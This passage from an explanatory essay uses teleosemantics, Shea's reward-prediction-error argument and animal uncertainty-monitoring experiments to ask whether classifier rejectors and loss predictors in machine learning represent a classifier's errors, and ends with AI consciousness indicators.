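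In a published comment on Sebastián and Artiga, Rosa Cao replies that many different early brain states can lead to the same later one, so the object may be the better correlate. She adds that some theories of this kind let one signal carry information about several things. On those theories, the flag carries information about both type C and the classifier's errors, and correlation alone doesn't favour either.

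A second criterion is what training rewarded. Egan quotes the philosopher Nicholas Shea's 2018 definition, under which an output can be a system's function because learning reinforced it or because a designer intended it. In loss regression, training moves the score towards this classifier's recorded losses. If the classifier had been right on type C, training would have rewarded a low score for type C.

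The third criterion is how the rest of the system uses the output. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, describe teleosemantics, a theory in which a sender produces a signal and a receiver acts on it. The signal's content is the relation to the world that explains why the receiver succeeds more often with the signal than without it. The theory also requires that selection, learning or design gave the sender and receiver a shared function, so it combines the second and third criteria. These two criteria can conflict in machine learning because developers can train a score for one purpose and use it for another.

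### Three rejectors compared

The table applies each criterion to three outputs from earlier sections.

| Output | What it correlates with | What training rewarded | What the system uses it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection head trained to a coverage target | At the joint optimum, inputs with clean labels | High values where the prediction head's log loss was low | Whether to answer |
| Deferral output equal to expert accuracy | The expert's accuracy | Predicting whether the expert was right | Comparing the expert with the best label |
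| Regression of a fixed classifier's loss | The classifier's error rate | Predicting this classifier's losses | Ranking inputs, or comparing risk with a refusal cost |

The criteria agree on the deferral output, which concerns the expert and contains nothing about the classifier.

Correlation and training history support different accounts of what the selection head represents. At the joint optimum, its output divides the inputs by how noisy their labels are, so going by correlation, it seems to represent a fact about the data. But each training update depended on the prediction head's loss, so going by training history, it seems to represent the classifier's performance. The system uses the output only to decide whether to answer, which requires only the boundary between accepted and rejected inputs.

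For loss regression, correlation can't distinguish the classifier's errors from label noise if the classifier is the best possible one, because its error rate then equals the label noise on every type of case. The training criterion still favours the classifier's errors. The verdict from use depends on how the hospital uses the scores. To meet a coverage target, it needs only their order, but to apply a refusal cost, it needs them to be error probabilities.

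After a classifier update, it also matters whether training or current use determines which classifier the score describes. Suppose the vendor corrects the classifier on type C, but the hospital keeps the old loss predictor, which still gives type C a score of 0.95. The score is accurate if it describes the old classifier, on which the predictor was trained, but badly wrong if it describes the new one, with which it is now used.

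Cao mentions a test by Shea that helps to choose among several correlations by checking which of them contributes to the system's success. Refusing type C inputs helps the original system because the classifier is wrong on them. If the classifier were right on them and nothing else about them changed, refusing them would not help. The correlation with the classifier's errors therefore explains the success, even though the correlation with type C is stronger.

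### Describing competence and directing who answers

Pain and Mann distinguish two relations that a signal has. Its *descriptive* relation is to the state of the world it corresponds to, and its *directive* relation is to the effect it should help bring about. In simple systems, each signal has one of each. In more complex systems, a signal can describe a situation without prompting any particular act.

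A selection head's output of 0 or 1 is close to the simple case, because it both corresponds to a loss above or below the cut-off and determines whether the system answers. The output of loss regression is more purely descriptive, because the score alone doesn't determine whether the system answers. That also depends on the refusal cost.

In joint training, a direction can make the matching description true. In the two-site example, "the classifier is unreliable at site 1" is true partly because the rejector sends those cases to the expert. Pain and Mann describe something similar in *predictive processing*, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce its prediction errors. On this theory, when a trained rat is about to press a lever, its brain predicts the sensations of pressing it. The prediction is false at first, and the rat makes it true by moving.

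### Shea's argument about reward signals

Shea's *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014) makes the philosophical argument closest to the case of a loss predictor. The argument concerns a brain signal that tracks errors in the brain's own predictions.

Shea begins with a sufficient condition for metarepresentation. A state is a metarepresentation if the conditions for its being correct or satisfied concern the content of another representation. The remark that a radiologist's report underestimates the size of a tumour meets this condition, but the remark that the report is handwritten doesn't, because it isn't about the report's content. The condition doesn't require concepts such as "belief" or "report", so a simple signal in the brain can meet it.

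Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in a monkey that had learned to expect juice about a second after a cue. When juice came without the cue, the neurons fired more. When the cue came first, they fired more after the cue but didn't respond to the juice. When no juice followed the cue, their firing dropped at the time the juice was due. The neurons therefore seem to signal the difference between actual and expected reward.

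In a simple model, V is the reward the animal expects from an action and r is the reward it gets. The error signal and the update are

δ = r − V, and V becomes V + αδ,

where α sets the speed of learning. If V is 0.6, r is 1 and α is 0.1, then δ is 0.4 and V rises to 0.64.

Shea concludes that the signal has two contents. Its indicative content is that the animal's representation of the expected reward differs from the current feedback by a certain amount. Its imperative content is to revise that representation up or down in proportion to the difference. Both concern the content of another representation, so the signal meets the condition.

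One possible reply is that the signal is only about the world, meaning something like "this reward was better than the action usually brings". Carruthers and Williams (2019) argue in *Comparative Metacognition* that one process can monitor another's output without representing that other process. Their argument would support this reply, although they apply it to other cases. For example, the brain's attention system monitors unattended sights and memories for anything relevant, but it assesses the things seen or remembered rather than the mental states themselves.

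The two readings give different results when the animal's expectation is wrong. Suppose an action brings an average reward of 0.8, the animal expects 0.6, and it gets 0.7. The error signal is positive, but it would be false if it meant that the reward was better than usual, since 0.7 is below the average. Raising the expectation is still the right correction, and Shea's reading explains why. This favours his reading, at least for a signal whose job is to correct an estimate.

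Sebastián and Artiga raise a more general difficulty for theories that combine correlation with function. If a state correlates with both an external stimulus and another representation, the theory needs a reason to say that the state's function is to carry information about one and not the other. They accept that a more specific account of function might provide a reason, but suspect that correlation would then play little part in determining what the state represents.

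Pain and Mann extend Shea's argument to predictive processing, a theory on which the brain contains many error signals about many kinds of prediction. They think that if this theory is right, these signals are metarepresentational too. In their version, the error signal is about the accuracy of a prediction, not the internal model that produced it.

### Does a loss predictor meet the same conditions?

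Unlike the dopamine signal, which follows the reward, a loss predictor estimates an error before the true label is known. Also unlike the dopamine signal, the loss predictor's output isn't used to revise the classifier when the classifier is fixed. The error used to train the classifier is a closer match to the dopamine signal.

Neither difference matters for Shea's sufficient condition. By the training criterion, a score of 0.95 on type C is correct if the classifier's answer has a 95% chance of being wrong. An answer of "no pneumonia" is wrong if the patient has pneumonia, so the score's correctness condition concerns the content of the answer. If the training criterion is the right account of when the score is correct, the loss predictor is a metarepresentation.

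The score equals the probability that the classifier is wrong on all four types. It can also be described using only the labels in the data, but that description has to switch labels exactly where the classifier's answer changes. The score of 0.95 on type C, where the classifier answers 0, is the probability of label 1, and the score on the other three types, where it answers 1, is the probability of label 0.

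The deferral output also meets the condition, because it is correct if the expert's answer has the stated chance of being right. It would then be a metarepresentation of the expert's answers. Sebastián and Artiga call attributing representations to others *mindreading* and attributing them to oneself *metacognition*. In those terms, this output is closer to mindreading.

Whether the selection head meets the condition depends on whether its output is descriptive. If the output means that the prediction head's loss is below a cut-off, it meets the condition because it concerns how well the predicted probabilities fit the truth. If the output is only an instruction to withhold an answer, the system can follow it whatever the answer's content. The instruction would then be about a representation but not about its content, like the remark about handwriting.

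The condition is easy to meet. Even the chest X-ray study's lookup table for 14 pathologies could qualify if a developer filled it with the classifier's error rates. As in Pain and Mann's version, the loss predictor represents the accuracy of an answer, not the classifier that gave it. Suppose three labels have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. If one classifier answers with the second label and another with the third, both are wrong 95% of the time. The loss predictor's target is the same for both, although the two classifiers never agree on these inputs.

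### Animals that decline hard trials

Animal behaviour researchers have a similar dispute about what a refusal shows. In experiments by Smith and colleagues, which Carruthers and Williams describe, a macaque has to judge, for example, which of two lines is longer. It gets a reward for a correct answer and a short time-out for a wrong one. It can also choose a symbol that skips to the next trial. Most macaques choose this symbol more often as the judgement gets harder, which Smith and colleagues take as evidence that the monkeys are aware of their own uncertainty.

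Hampton tested memory instead. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, macaques saw a picture and had to pick it out after a delay, but on some trials they could decline the test and get a less preferred food. After longer delays, they remembered less and declined more tests.

*Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* reports a later experiment on this side of the dispute. Monkeys saw a series of images and were then tested on the order of two of them, though they could decline some of the tests. They did best when many images had come between the two and declined more tests when few had. They were also more accurate on tests they chose to take than on those they had to take. The researchers concluded that monkeys can introspect about how reliable their memories are.

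A rejector that has learned only about label noise can produce the same two results. Suppose the classifier is the best possible one for the four types, and the rejector refuses the noisier types, B and D. The rejector then refuses the harder inputs, and the classifier is right on 95% of the accepted inputs, compared with 78.75% of all inputs. Better performance on chosen trials can come from declining the harder kinds of trial. A stricter control compares chosen and forced trials of the same kind, since a preference for easy kinds can't produce a difference there.

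Researchers have also tried to remove stimulus cues that could explain the animals' choices. *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory* notes that some suggest an animal could pass Hampton's test by declining whenever a picture looks complicated or hard to remember. In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, monkeys and humans moved through a series of very different tasks, so an aversion learned to particular stimuli in one task would be little help in the next. Their use of the uncertainty response still carried over. This result counts against simple learned aversion, but Carruthers and Williams don't rely on that explanation, and they accept that monkeys make flexible decisions.

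Their own explanation is that the monkey imagines the likely result of each choice, expects a time-out from a hard judgement, and prefers to skip it. This requires an estimate of risk but no representation of the monkey's own uncertainty. Capuchin monkeys didn't make good use of the option to skip until the task was changed to have six items instead of two, which cut the chance of a lucky guess from 50% to about 17%. Chow's rule would produce the same change. If skipping counted as a loss of 0.6 and a wrong answer as a loss of 1, a monkey that could only guess should answer with two items and skip with six. But an animal that monitored its uncertainty would also have more reason to skip with six items, so the result is consistent with both explanations.

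Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2019) designed a more direct test, which Carruthers and Williams report. Autistic adults and matched non-autistic adults did a skipping task modelled on the animal experiments and explicitly rated their confidence. If both tasks depend on monitoring one's own uncertainty, people who are good at one should tend to be good at the other, but the correlation was nearly zero in both groups. The autistic group did as well as the other group on the skipping task but worse on the confidence ratings. The ability to work out what other people are thinking was related to the confidence ratings but not to skipping. Carruthers and Williams conclude that the skipping task probably doesn't involve metacognition, though they acknowledge it could depend on a separate, implicit kind.

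Part of the disagreement is about the word "metacognition". In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers distinguishes processes that control other processes from those that represent them, and argues that Smith and colleagues often conflate the two. Proust (2019) argues that animals and people can reliably monitor their own thinking without representing their mental states as mental states. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* attributes to Perner a related distinction between being in a state and knowing that one is in it.

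Rejecting by the classifier's own confidence resembles being in a state of uncertainty, because the threshold acts directly on the classifier's uncertainty. A separate loss predictor adds a second state that can disagree with the first. On type C, for example, the classifier is 90% confident, while the loss predictor estimates a 95% chance of error. But nothing in the loss predictor's training identifies the numbers it learns to predict as another model's mistakes, so it may represent errors without representing them as errors. Carruthers and Williams allow for this possibility in animals, and compare it to thinking "that might be dangerous" about a shape in the forest that is in fact a bear.

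The animal research also suggests a requirement that Shea's condition lacks. According to *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty*, researchers generally require metacognition of either kind to depend on private cues, which the animal generates itself. A loss predictor that receives only the X-ray has no such cues, so it fails this requirement even if it meets Shea's condition. One that uses the classifier's internal activations might pass, but only if those activations contribute something the X-ray alone wouldn't. The evidence for this from language models was weak.

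### Monitoring as an indicator of consciousness

Metarepresentation is central to some theories of consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes higher-order thought theory, which holds that a mental state is conscious if and only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. Critics ask whether the higher-order state must itself be conscious. If it must, the theory leads to an infinite regress, and if not, it is unclear how an unconscious state could make another one conscious.

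Butlin, Long and others listed possible indicators of consciousness in AI systems, based on neuroscientific theories. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises one of them, HOT-3, as "agency guided by a general belief formation and action selection system" that updates its beliefs through metacognitive monitoring. In that paper, the researchers tested language models for this one indicator and said they were not evaluating whether the models are conscious.

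An ordinary rejector doesn't meet this description, because it doesn't change the classifier's label probabilities and so updates no beliefs. A hospital could use a loss predictor to correct those probabilities, as in the earlier calculation for type C. That would add a kind of updating, but a system that only labels X-rays would still lack general belief formation and action selection.

The monitoring part of the indicator is much easier to satisfy. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) tested an artificial agent with and without its "self-model", a component that re-represents the agent's internal state. The researchers predicted that removing it would make the agent's confidence worse at separating right from wrong answers without harming its task performance, and they report that the quality of its confidence did depend on the self-model. Any separate loss predictor for a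 fixed classifier, even a table with 14 entries, would show the same pattern by design, because removing it takes away the error estimates and leaves the classifier's answers unchanged.
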